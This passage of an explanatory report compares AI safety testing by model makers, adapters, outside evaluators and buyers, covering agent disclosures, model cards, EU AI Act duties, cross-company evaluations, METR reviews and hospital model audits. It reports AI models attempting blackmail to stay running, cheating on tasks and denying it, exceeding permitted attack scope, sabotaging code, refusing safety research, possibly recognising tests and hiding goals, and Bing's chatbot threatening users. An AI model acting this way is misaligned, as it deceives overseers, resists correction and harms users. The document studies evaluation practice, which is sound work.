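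Many organizations that adapt a model don't change its weights. They give it instructions and connect it to tools such as a browser or a customer database, which makes it an agent. It may still refuse the same requests in conversation, but the original developer's tests of a chat model can't show what the agent will do with a customer's files. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) argues that current evaluations look at base models or finished applications and miss the components in between and how they interact.

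### What companies publish about their agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines what companies disclose about 30 widely used agents. The researchers chose general-purpose products that were publicly available by the end of 2025 and either came from prominent companies or attracted a lot of public interest. For each agent, they filled in 45 fields from public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with the companies, and a second annotator checked every entry. The companies had four weeks to make corrections, but only four companies gave substantive comments.

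Nearly all of the 30 agents relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Only these three companies and Chinese developers ran their own models. Of the 240 safety entries (eight for each agent), 135 had no public information. Companies disclosed no internal safety results for 25 agents, and there was no information about outside testing for 23.

In Staufer and colleagues' sample, no company that built an agent on another company's model had published a system card for it, which is a report on a product's abilities and risks. Four agents had a system card that covered the agent and not just its base model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four came from companies that had trained the underlying model. The researchers could document outside testing for only three agents, all from OpenAI and Anthropic.

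Builders seem to publish more, but pride in their own models is only one possible reason. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also large, governments watch them closely, and they have made public commitments about safety. Moonshot also trains its own models, but it had information for only one of the eight safety fields, tying for last place. OpenAI published a detailed card for ChatGPT Agent, but safeguards in its AgentKit, which lets customers build agents, were generally optional modules that customers had to switch on. Since OpenAI made both products, the difference must come from something other than who made them, such as who controls the finished agent.

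The software company HubSpot adapts OpenAI's models, the only ones its Breeze agents run on, and its customers configure the agents for their own businesses. Staufer and colleagues describe the deployed agent as a joint product of the platform and the customer. HubSpot disclosed that a security firm had tried to break into Breeze, but did not disclose the firm's methods or findings.

### What model cards leave out

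Thousands of smaller adapters share fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, a website for publishing models and data. They can describe each model in a model card, a short document about the model's purpose, training and testing. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) covers about 98,000 models on the site. Of these, 9,555 (9.8%) had content in a field for safety risks, and 16.7% had content in a field for technical limitations.

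The low figures partly reflect how the researchers collected the data. The field for intended use was empty for every model in the study, yet *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), which examined 100 model cards from the same site, lists intended use among the topics that cards repeatedly cover. The larger study must have missed this information, so it may have missed some safety information too. It also mixed original models with fine-tuned ones.

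*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) looked at models derived from Meta's small Llama-3.2-1B. The researchers found 1,253 of them and used keywords to select 521 with potentially useful descriptions. A language model then answered four yes-or-no questions about each description.

| What the description documented | Models | Share of the 521 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training method | 436 | 84% |
| Task | 422 | 81% |
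| Training data | 148 | 28% |
| Safety intentions or measures | 60 | 12% |

Even the 12% probably overstates testing, because a card could count for stating a safety goal without reporting a result. But Llama-3.2-1B is small enough for students and hobbyists to train at home, and many of these models may never have had a user other than their maker, so the figures are poor evidence of what a company does before selling a product.

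Builders' own model cards can also leave testing to others. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) found that almost all the recommended cards it examined discussed biases and performance limits, but they lacked thorough risk assessments and few described tests for harmful output. Some advised users to carry out further risk assessments. An organization that adapts a model will skip this work if it assumes the builder has already done it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a separate safety card that would record which base a model comes from, how its makers trained it for safety, and whether they expect others to fine-tune it.

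### Unpublished tests and missing tests

A company can test a product thoroughly without publishing anything about it. Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" when they could find no public information and "None" only when they had confirmed an absence. Most of the gaps in their safety data therefore show only a lack of public information.

Auditors who rely on public documents can count only the companies that both test their product and publish the results. Suppose 60% of builders and 60% of adapters test. If 80% of the builders that test publish their results, but only 20% of the adapters that test do, auditors will find results for 48% of builders and 12% of adapters. Builders will appear four times as likely to test, though both groups test at the same rate.

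Such a difference in publishing is plausible because a builder that sells access to its model has customers who want documents before they build on it, and regulators who may ask for them. An adapter's customers may be satisfied with a security certificate. Many of the business platforms in the Index had one, and Staufer and colleagues observe that these platforms mostly treat safety as legal compliance and data security. Their annotators recorded only information about the agent itself, so an adapter that had carefully reviewed the builder's tests and decided to rely on them would look the same in the Index as one that had never read them.

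Buyers still can't use test results that adapters don't publish. But to find out whether adapters check less because of who they think made the model, researchers have to ask them or watch them work. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for a 2023 study. The engineers often did not see the questions in responsible AI guidelines as theirs to answer. Widder and Nafus connect this to the way developers assemble AI systems from modules that many people work on in turn, so that each person can see harm as the responsibility of someone earlier or later in the chain.

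This is the adapter's position as a customer, and it fits the Index's finding that platforms leave safeguards to their users. But not all of the engineers were adapters, and the interviews covered responsibility, not how much testing the engineers did. An engineer who thinks the builder should answer for a fault might still test for it, if only to avoid losing customers.

### When EU law treats an adapter as the maker

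Under the EU's AI Act, whether a company counts as the provider of a high-risk system depends on what it does, regardless of how it sees itself. According to the AI Act Service Desk's page for Article 25, a company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a "substantial modification" to one that remains high-risk, or changes an ordinary system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. A company that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants could become the provider in this last way without changing the model's weights. The original provider then stops being the provider of that specific system.

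Like buyers' duties, these rules do not apply yet. The EU postponed them through an amending law published in its Official Journal on July 24, 2026, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring now apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2, 2028. In June 2026, CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on what "substantial modification" means.

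Rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking them since August 2, 2026. For models already on the market when the rules began, companies have until August 2027 to comply. In its guidelines on these rules, the Commission (2025) says an adapter becomes the provider of a modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). It uses the one-third threshold for computing power as the indicator of such a change. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a large model on the same data takes more computing power than training a small one.

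A fine-tune like those of Cao and colleagues falls far below the line. Take a base model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights) whose builder trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process. These figures are close to those of Llama-3.1-8B. A common approximation puts training at six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the original training took

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations.

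One third of this is 2.4 × 10²³. Suppose the adapter trains the model on 1,600 examples of 500 tokens each, or 800,000 tokens in total. That takes about

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (8 × 10⁵) ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁶ operations.

The adapter has used about one six-millionth of the computing needed to reach the threshold. Reaching it would take about 10 billion examples of this length. If the adapter didn't know and couldn't estimate how much computing the original training took, the Commission's fallback threshold for a model without systemic risk would be a third of 10²³ operations, and the fine-tune would still be nearly a million times too small.

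Training on 1,600 examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with harmful requests from 0.7% to between 34% and 59%. The computing power used to adapt a model is a reasonable sign of how much its abilities have changed, but a poor sign of whether it still refuses harmful requests. A company that stays below the computing threshold normally has no duty to test for this under the rules for general-purpose models. The law can still treat the company as the provider of the AI system it builds around the model, even though it doesn't treat it as the provider of the model itself. The company then has whatever duties apply to that system.

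Cursor seems to be above the threshold. According to *Model Drop*, from the newsletter handyai (2026), Cursor's own training accounted for 85% of the computing that went into Composer 2.5, which would be 5.7 times what the base model required. If Composer counts as a general-purpose model and Cursor offers it in the EU, Cursor would probably be its provider.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that even adapters above the threshold need to document only their changes and new training data, not the whole model. They must evaluate the model and test it adversarially only if it has systemic risk, which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the final interpretation of the Act belongs to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

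## The same model tested by its maker and by outsiders

A second test of a company's model can show whether the company overlooked faults in it, which published documents can't. If two parties test the same model, any difference in the faults they find must come from the testers and their methods. Using the same model avoids a weakness of the hospital surveys, in which builders and buyers ran different systems.

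Even when makers and outsiders test the same model, they differ in knowledge, access and incentives, and they often use different tests, so comparing their results does not isolate the effect of beliefs about who made the model. If outsiders find more faults, the maker may have checked its own work less strictly, or the outsiders may have used a test that the maker had not thought of.

### Two companies test each other's models

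In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Like the Claude models, o3 and o4-mini can reason at length before answering. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models, so the results don't show what ordinary customers would have encountered.

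In OpenAI's tests, both Claude models matched o3's perfect score at keeping a password secret and did slightly better than o3 at following the deploying company's instructions when a user pushed against them. To test jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to answer requests it should refuse, OpenAI used 60 forbidden questions in about 20 variations each. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. When asked for facts without web access, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but also more false ones. OpenAI also ran 100 trials of each of 13 scenarios that tempted models to deceive, and found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

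*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* summarizes tests in which Anthropic used agents built on Claude to hold thousands of simulated conversations with its own models and OpenAI's. OpenAI's o3 behaved better than Anthropic's Opus 4 on most measures. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help with simulated requests about making drugs, developing bioweapons and planning terrorist attacks. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were the most likely to go along with a simulated user's delusions. Every model attempted blackmail in some artificial scenarios where doing so could keep it running.

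If the companies had gone easy on their own models, Claude's lead over OpenAI's models should have been larger in Anthropic's tests than in OpenAI's. Let *C* be the average safety score of the Claude models and *G* that of OpenAI's, with a subscript for the tester. The home advantage is then

*H* = (*C*_Anthropic − *G*_Anthropic) − (*C*_OpenAI − *G*_OpenAI).

The companies used different tests and no common score, so nobody can calculate *H* for this exercise. The results give little sign that it was large. Anthropic rated a competitor's model above its own. OpenAI's staff read many of the jailbreak answers and concluded that most of Claude's apparent deficit came from mistakes by the automatic grader, which often misclassified Claude's indirect refusals. However, both companies had agreed to publish, and each knew the other would read its findings, so a company might be less generous when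 testing a rival's model privately.

Even if *H* were measured, it would reflect differences in test methods as well as loyalty. OpenAI's red-teamers found some of the test conversations by attacking particular models, and OpenAI then replayed those conversations on the others. Such tests are good at catching the weaknesses of the models they came from but may miss Claude's, which would make Claude look better in OpenAI's tests. In Anthropic's tests, Claude models did much of the scoring, and the text-based setup may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. Both would make Claude look better there too.

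It is harder to say whether either company's models did worse than the company had believed. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its existing research priorities, and that the good results for o3 confirmed its internal results. It credited Anthropic with testing some subjects outside its usual benchmarks, such as whistleblowing. The summary of Anthropic's findings mentions bioweapons and terrorism when describing one weakness, while OpenAI refers to "disallowed content, such as hate speech or illicit advice". Someone who read only OpenAI's account would probably think the problem was milder. The wording may reflect leniency toward its own models or ordinary public relations, but one example isn't enough to tell which.

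OpenAI warned against treating the results as a strict comparison, because each company knew its own models better and had better access to them. Anthropic acknowledged that its scenarios were artificial.

No second exchange of this kind between two AI companies is known. According to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*, Anthropic said at the time that it expected closely coordinated efforts to remain a small part of its work. One-way testing has continued. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which models from several companies sabotaged code and assisted fraud. Two of the five researchers work at Anthropic and one at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Including an outsider may limit any favoritism, but Anthropic's competitors had no similar chance to choose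 the scenarios.

### When outsiders read the maker's evidence

We can learn more about testers from a disagreement when both sides have looked at the same evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several reports Anthropic wrote about the risks of its own models. Anthropic answered METR's questions and shared unpublished material, so METR judged much of the same evidence as Anthropic's staff. Their incentives still differed, because Anthropic earns money from the models.

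The first of these reports covered the models Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of the models' own misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report alongside an internal review and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

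In February 2026, Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepts the conclusion but finds several arguments for it weak. METR thought the model might recognize artificial tests and behave better in them, which would make good results less reassuring. It also thought Anthropic had too little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the model could hide bad goals from its tests, while METR was uncertain.

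METR's doubts came partly from its own testing. When it measured how long a task each model could complete, it found that Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs and Opus 4.5 in five, although it had changed its methods for detecting cheating in between. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. METR regarded such misbehavior as only weak evidence that the model had some misaligned goals, but thought the model might well have other faults of similar severity that Anthropic had not caught.

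Two separate tests can turn such a suspicion into a rough estimate. Suppose the maker finds *n*₁ faults, an outsider finds *n*₂, and *m* of these are the same. If the two searches are independent and all faults are equally easy to find, the total number of faults is about

*N* ≈ *n*₁*n*₂/*m*.

In an invented example, the maker finds 40 faults and the outsider finds 20, including 10 that the maker also found. The maker has found half of the faults the outsider found, so it has probably found about half of all faults, which puts the total at about 80. Together they have found 50, leaving about 30 that neither has noticed. Some faults are obvious to everyone, which increases the overlap and makes this estimate too low. Companies and their reviewers could make such estimates if they recorded individual faults in the same way.

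Anthropic revised its report after METR commented. METR then withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones, but kept its objection about tests that the model might recognize. METR also said it was more confident in the conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

### Checking only the worrying answers

METR's second review of 2026 found something that looked more like favoritism. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, based mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The crucial survey question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

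Of the 16 respondents, three initially thought this likely and two thought it already possible. Anthropic then contacted these five and reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering a different question. METR considered Anthropic's summary inaccurate and expected a correction.

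Asking people to clarify surprising answers is reasonable, but Anthropic followed up only with those whose answers implied more risk. If two of the other 11 had also misread the question and would have given a worrying answer on reflection, nobody would have found out. This kind of checking can only make the result more reassuring. The selective follow-up also fits what Trouche and colleagues argue, that people examine an argument more carefully when they disagree with its conclusion. Anthropic seems to have expected a particular conclusion, since the survey described the abilities as ones "we don't expect to see". METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

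Another problem was that the lowest estimate people could choose was "less than a 50% chance". If all 16 had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have chosen the most reassuring answer.

METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, but agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence. METR's own evaluations suggested that the model could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. The checking was therefore weak but probably reached the right answer. This case can't show whether pride, commercial interest or haste caused the weakness, since Anthropic's staff might have designed an equally poor survey about a competitor's model.

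Anthropic's next report also revealed a limit of outside review. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The August report also covered later developments, so the change does not prove that Anthropic was too lenient in February. But Anthropic revised its February verdict on chemical and biological risks after discovering that its bioweapon filters had missed contractors' conversations for eleven months, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes. METR had not reviewed that part of the February report, and even a careful reading is unlikely to have uncovered a gap that Anthropic itself had not noticed.

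### Tests by governments

Some Claude models before Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research, and the UK's AI Security Institute found this problem more often than their maker, Anthropic, did. Anthropic did not consider the refusals a significant obstacle in its own research, but in a passage that METR quotes, it acknowledged that they were especially common in the institute's tests. Opus 4.6 refused such work much less often. Anthropic privately told METR what had caused the change, and METR dropped an objection as a result. The institute may have noticed the refusals because it asked for different kinds of work, which would have nothing to do with who made the model.

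The institute also tested five advanced models on cybersecurity tasks in 2026. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. In a separate evaluation that began on July 25, the institute identified 19 cases of models going beyond the systems they had permission to attack. OpenAI reported that two involved its GPT‑5.6 Sol and the rest involved another laboratory's models. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) identifies that laboratory as Anthropic. Comparing the two companies would also require the number of runs for each model.

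These findings show that outside tests can expose bad behavior in models from companies that already test extensively, but not that the companies would have found it if someone else had made the models. To find that out, the institute would need to compare how each company tests its own models and a rival's on the same tasks.

### How often do agents cheat?

Cheating is useful for comparing testers because several groups have measured it. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well on a task without doing what the task was meant to achieve. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. It includes cheating rates for 20 models, each averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that had to free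 up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using.

The table combines figures from the tracker with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Maker | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
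| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models may be due to chance. A model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%, so a single scenario could explain nearly all of Fable's rate. Chance can't explain Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate of 62.8%, and that model must have cheated in many scenarios. Google's models also differ greatly from one another, so a buyer who judged them by the maker's name alone would often be wrong.

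These rates are hard to compare with those in the makers' own documents. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that companies can't train on them, which also means a maker can't simply repeat the test. A maker that published a lower cheating rate might have used easier scenarios or a narrower definition of cheating. There are no known figures from both a maker and Gray Swan for the same model on the same scenarios.

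Outsiders' results also differ widely from one another. In *Every Model Cheats*, a study for the security company Dreadnode, Kouremetis (2026) examined 22 models on tasks from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. On average, the models passed 41.5% of runs but only 26.1% without cheating, so about 15% of all runs were passes obtained by cheating. The US standards agency NIST had earlier found cheating in 0.3% of Cybench records. The two groups studied different sets of runs, and Dreadnode audited each run individually. Still, if two outside testers can get rates about 50 times apart, a similar gap between a maker and an outsider would not be good evidence that the maker was biased.

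The difference in what testers looked for is more telling. According to Kouremetis, Anthropic published a success rate of nearly 100% for Opus 4.6 on Cybench without auditing the runs for cheating. A high score helps a company sell its model, so the company has less reason to read through the successful runs. A buyer has more reason, because it needs the agent to work on tasks whose answers are not available anywhere. But Anthropic also regarded the benchmark as saturated, meaning too easy to show differences between strong models, and that alone could explain why it did not study the runs more closely.

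### The case for outsiders, and the case for insiders

Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, that companies need outsiders to find faults in their models. Outside researchers are more independent and more numerous than any company's staff, and they have a wider range of expertise. But many have no clear way to report a fault, and some fear that a company will close their accounts or sue them. Longpre and colleagues proposed standard fault reports, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a system for sending reports to every company whose models may have the same fault.

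Numbers can matter a lot when a fault is rare. If each of *n* testers independently has a chance *q* of finding a fault, the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

In November 2026, 4,508 people took part in a public red-teaming contest run by Gray Swan. If each had a 0.1% chance of finding a particular fault, the chance that at least one would find it would be about 99%. For a team of 50, it would be about 5%. Real testers copy one another and try similar ideas, so the crowd's actual advantage would be smaller than this, but still large.

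The usual reply is that insiders know more and see more. If their knowledge makes each of the 50 staff twenty times as likely as an outsider to find the fault, their combined chance of finding it rises from 5% to about 64%. Outsiders have no chance of finding a fault visible only in training records or internal logs, however many of them there are. Bowman (2025) writes in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that Anthropic's first sabotage report took six months and information from hundreds of people. No outside reviewer could have assembled that evidence without the company's help.

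METR's experience supports both arguments. Private answers from Anthropic resolved several of METR's objections, so some of its initial criticism came from not knowing enough. But Anthropic also told METR that one of its sabotage experiments had methodological flaws and probably overstated how well Opus 4.6 could carry out harmful side tasks unnoticed. An outsider with only the published report would have accepted the result. The disclosure made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undiscovered errors.

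### Outsiders have interests too

An outside tester didn't make the model, so it has no attachment to it as its own work, but it may have other reasons to be too harsh or too lenient. Finding faults brings attention, and a security company whose tests uncover widespread cheating has something to sell to worried customers. That is a reason to check the company's methods but not to dismiss its results. A tester can also end up grading a system it helped to make. Gray Swan's tracker includes results for a version of an Nvidia model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", which suggests that the company had a part in making it. Gray Swan publishes an independence policy, but readers should still compare results for its own systems with someone else's tests.

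But outside reviewers also have reasons to be lenient. A reviewer who embarrasses a company may not get access to its next model, and a paid reviewer also risks losing a customer. METR reviewed Anthropic's reports under a nondisclosure agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. METR wants to end this veto power, which Anthropic did not use. Anthropic asked for no cuts to the review of automated research, and METR rephrased one minor point in the other review to protect confidential information.

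A veto can affect reviews even if a company never uses it, because reviewers may soften their criticism in advance. METR twice agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion while criticizing the arguments for it, which could reflect either honest judgment or caution about losing access. However, it publicly disputed Anthropic's summary of its own staff survey, which a reviewer eager to please would probably have avoided. Anthropic also let METR say throughout that a review was under way, so a veto would have been conspicuous. The evaluators who now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI have more access, but they also depend on the companies for it.

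Participants in Gray Swan's contests attack models without being told their names or makers, which removes one source of bias, although some may guess the maker from a model's style. Prizes for successful attacks give participants a reason to try hard against every model. In the November contest, the share of attacks that succeeded ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

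The same contests could directly test whether beliefs about who made a model affect how hard people check it. Gray Swan could randomly show some participants the maker's name and hide it from others, then compare how long each group spends on each model and how many faults it finds. To study loyalty, it could invite employees of AI companies and see whether they spend less effort on a model when they know their own company made it.

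## Incident reports from builders, adapters and buyers

Incident reports cover faults that got past an organization's checks, and the better ones record who noticed the fault and how long that took. For each case, it helps to know who made the system, who the organization believed had made it, what the organization tested, who found the fault and when, and what could explain the lapse other than beliefs about who made the system. The reports are least helpful on those beliefs. In the cases below, the maker was known, but the reports don't record whether staff thought of the system as their own or checked it differently for that reason.

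### A sepsis model that hospitals bought

About a third of patients who die in American hospitals have sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages organs. In 2018, the health record vendor Epic Systems released a model to warn clinicians of sepsis early, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic had developed the model on data from about 405,000 patient encounters. Hospitals therefore had some reason to think the vendor had already tested it.

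Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model in June 2021. They used the records of 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). The model's AUROC, the chance that it scores a patient who develops sepsis above one who doesn't, was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases in the Michigan test, according to a later review, *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*.

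The sepsis model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. In 1,000 hospital stays, almost 200 would have an alert, and about 23 of those would involve sepsis. Roughly another 46 stays would involve sepsis but have no alert.

Singh attributes the gap between the two AUROC figures to how Epic developed the model. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well by that standard by detecting what clinicians have already noticed. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to Medicare's and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not the one that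 matters to patients.

This complicates the survey results on local evaluation. A hospital that repeated Epic's test on its own records, using Epic's definition, might have got a figure close to Epic's. It could then have truthfully reported that it had tested the model for accuracy.

Epic disputed the study. According to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, Epic told Pew Charitable Trusts that the researchers had not calibrated the model to their own patients, had defined sepsis differently and had overlooked two other studies of the product. The same criticism about calibration could be made of any hospital that used the model without calibrating it.

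Results differed greatly between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version produced AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that researchers studying more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals linked the model's accuracy to characteristics of the hospitals. A vendor's accuracy figure can therefore be correct where the vendor measured it but badly wrong elsewhere.

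In April 2020, before the researchers had published anything, the hospital at Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained that there were too many (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021, *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*). The formal test began after the university's health system asked Singh to chair a committee on its use of machine learning and he became curious about vendors that disclosed little about how their tools worked, Healthcare Innovation reports. The secrecy seems to have made him look harder, but a colleague's undocumented model might have made him just as curious.

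Other hospitals may have been slow to test the model for reasons other than special trust in Epic. One possible reason is that they had little information about it. Stanford's *Flying in the Dark* reports that Jonathan Lu and colleagues examined the documentation of a dozen Epic models and found that only a third had been tested outside the setting where Epic trained them. Sepsis is also hard to define, and many hospitals lack staff who can run such a test.

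### What happened after the test

Epic released a second version of the model in 2022. It now defined sepsis by Sepsis-3, an international consensus standard, and hospitals could fine-tune it on their own past patients. Epic said it had begun work on it in February 2021, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022). That was four months before the Michigan study appeared, so bad publicity from the study can't have started the redesign, although customers' complaints might have.

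These hospitals are adapters in a small way because they fine-tune the model. Four health systems tested the fine-tuned model in a study that followed 227,091 hospital visits (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

| Measure | First version | Second version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC in Epic's own tests | 0.76–0.83 | 0.83–0.86 |
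| AUROC at the four health systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of alerts that were correct, with the alarm set to catch 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

For the second version, the vendor's figures and the outsiders' roughly agree, which makes it more likely that the earlier dispute was mostly about definitions and differences between hospitals, not about a vendor overrating its own work. But on Epic's recommendation, the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, which removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. The AUROC also fell to between 0.75 and 0.86 when they instead tested whether each individual score predicted sepsis within four hours.

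The same study shows that organizations can keep using a model long after its faults are published. In August 2025, 95 health care organizations were using the second version, and more than 100 were still using the first. All four health systems in the study had used the first version to trigger alerts before they switched. Michigan switched in about November 2024, more than three years after its own researchers published their criticism, so the hospital had apparently turned the alerts back on after the 2020 pause. It may have had good reasons, since a weak alarm can be better than none and a buyer can't rebuild a vendor's model.

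### A buyer that had built a rival

Stanford's hospital system checked another Epic product, an index that predicts whether a patient will die within a year. Unusually, Stanford researchers had built their own model for the same purpose. Gensheimer (2025), in *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model*, tested both on outpatients with metastatic cancer (cancer that has spread). Among the 1,283 patients whose one-year outcome was known, Epic's index had an AUROC of 0.73 and Stanford's model had 0.82. Epic had stated an AUROC of 0.86 for its index in cancer patients.

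One measure in the study would have misled a less careful buyer. Of the patients whom Epic's index rated high-risk, 38% died within a year. Epic had reported only 25% for its high-risk group, so the index seems to have done better than promised. But far more of the Stanford patients were going to die whatever the index predicted: 23% of them died within a year, compared with about 1.5% in the population Epic used. To allow for this, we can ask how much a high-risk rating multiplies the odds of death:

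multiplier = (odds of death among patients rated high-risk) / (odds of death among all patients).

In Epic's population this was (0.25/0.75) / (0.015/0.985), or about 22. At Stanford it was (0.38/0.62) / (0.23/0.77), or about 2. A high-risk rating that was very informative in the general population gave little information about a patient with advanced cancer.

The comparison put Epic's model at a disadvantage. Gensheimer chose these patients partly because Stanford's model had already made predictions for them. That model was designed for metastatic cancer and trained on Stanford's own records, including doctors' notes, whereas Epic's had to work for every adult patient. Epic had also told customers that its index might work less well for cancer patients because it doesn't account for cancer stage. Epic's figure of 0.86 was for cancer patients in general, who are probably easier to rank than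 patients who all have advanced disease.

A simpler explanation than not-invented-here bias, in which the makers of one model look for faults in another, is that oncologists saw scores that didn't fit their own patients and had the data to check. Building a model had given them the skills to test another and something to compare it with. Nong and colleagues explained the link between building and testing in the hospital surveys the same way. The study does treat the models slightly differently, in that it recommends independent validation for vendors' models, while the earlier validation studies it cites for Stanford's model come from Stanford's own group.

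### Microsoft and Bing

Much less is documented about companies that adapt a language model. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot ran on an OpenAI model that Microsoft later confirmed was GPT-4. Within days, users published conversations in which the chatbot insulted or threatened them, and it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Microsoft said that chats of 15 or more questions could confuse the model. Ten days after the launch, the company limited each conversation to five questions.

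Outsiders found the fault in about a week by holding long conversations with the system, which took no access to the model's internals. Microsoft said it had not fully envisioned people talking to a search engine for entertainment. In its explanations at the time, the company did not say how many long conversations its testers had tried, so it's impossible to tell whether they skipped them or had them and saw nothing alarming.

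In June 2023, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against adding GPT-4 to Bing before training it further. If that is right, Microsoft was more confident in the model than its builder was, whereas an adapter might be expected to rely too heavily on the builder's tests. Microsoft was also racing Google to bring chatbots to web search, which explains the hurry without reference to beliefs about who made the model. Because Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, its managers may not have thought of GPT-4 as an outsider's model.

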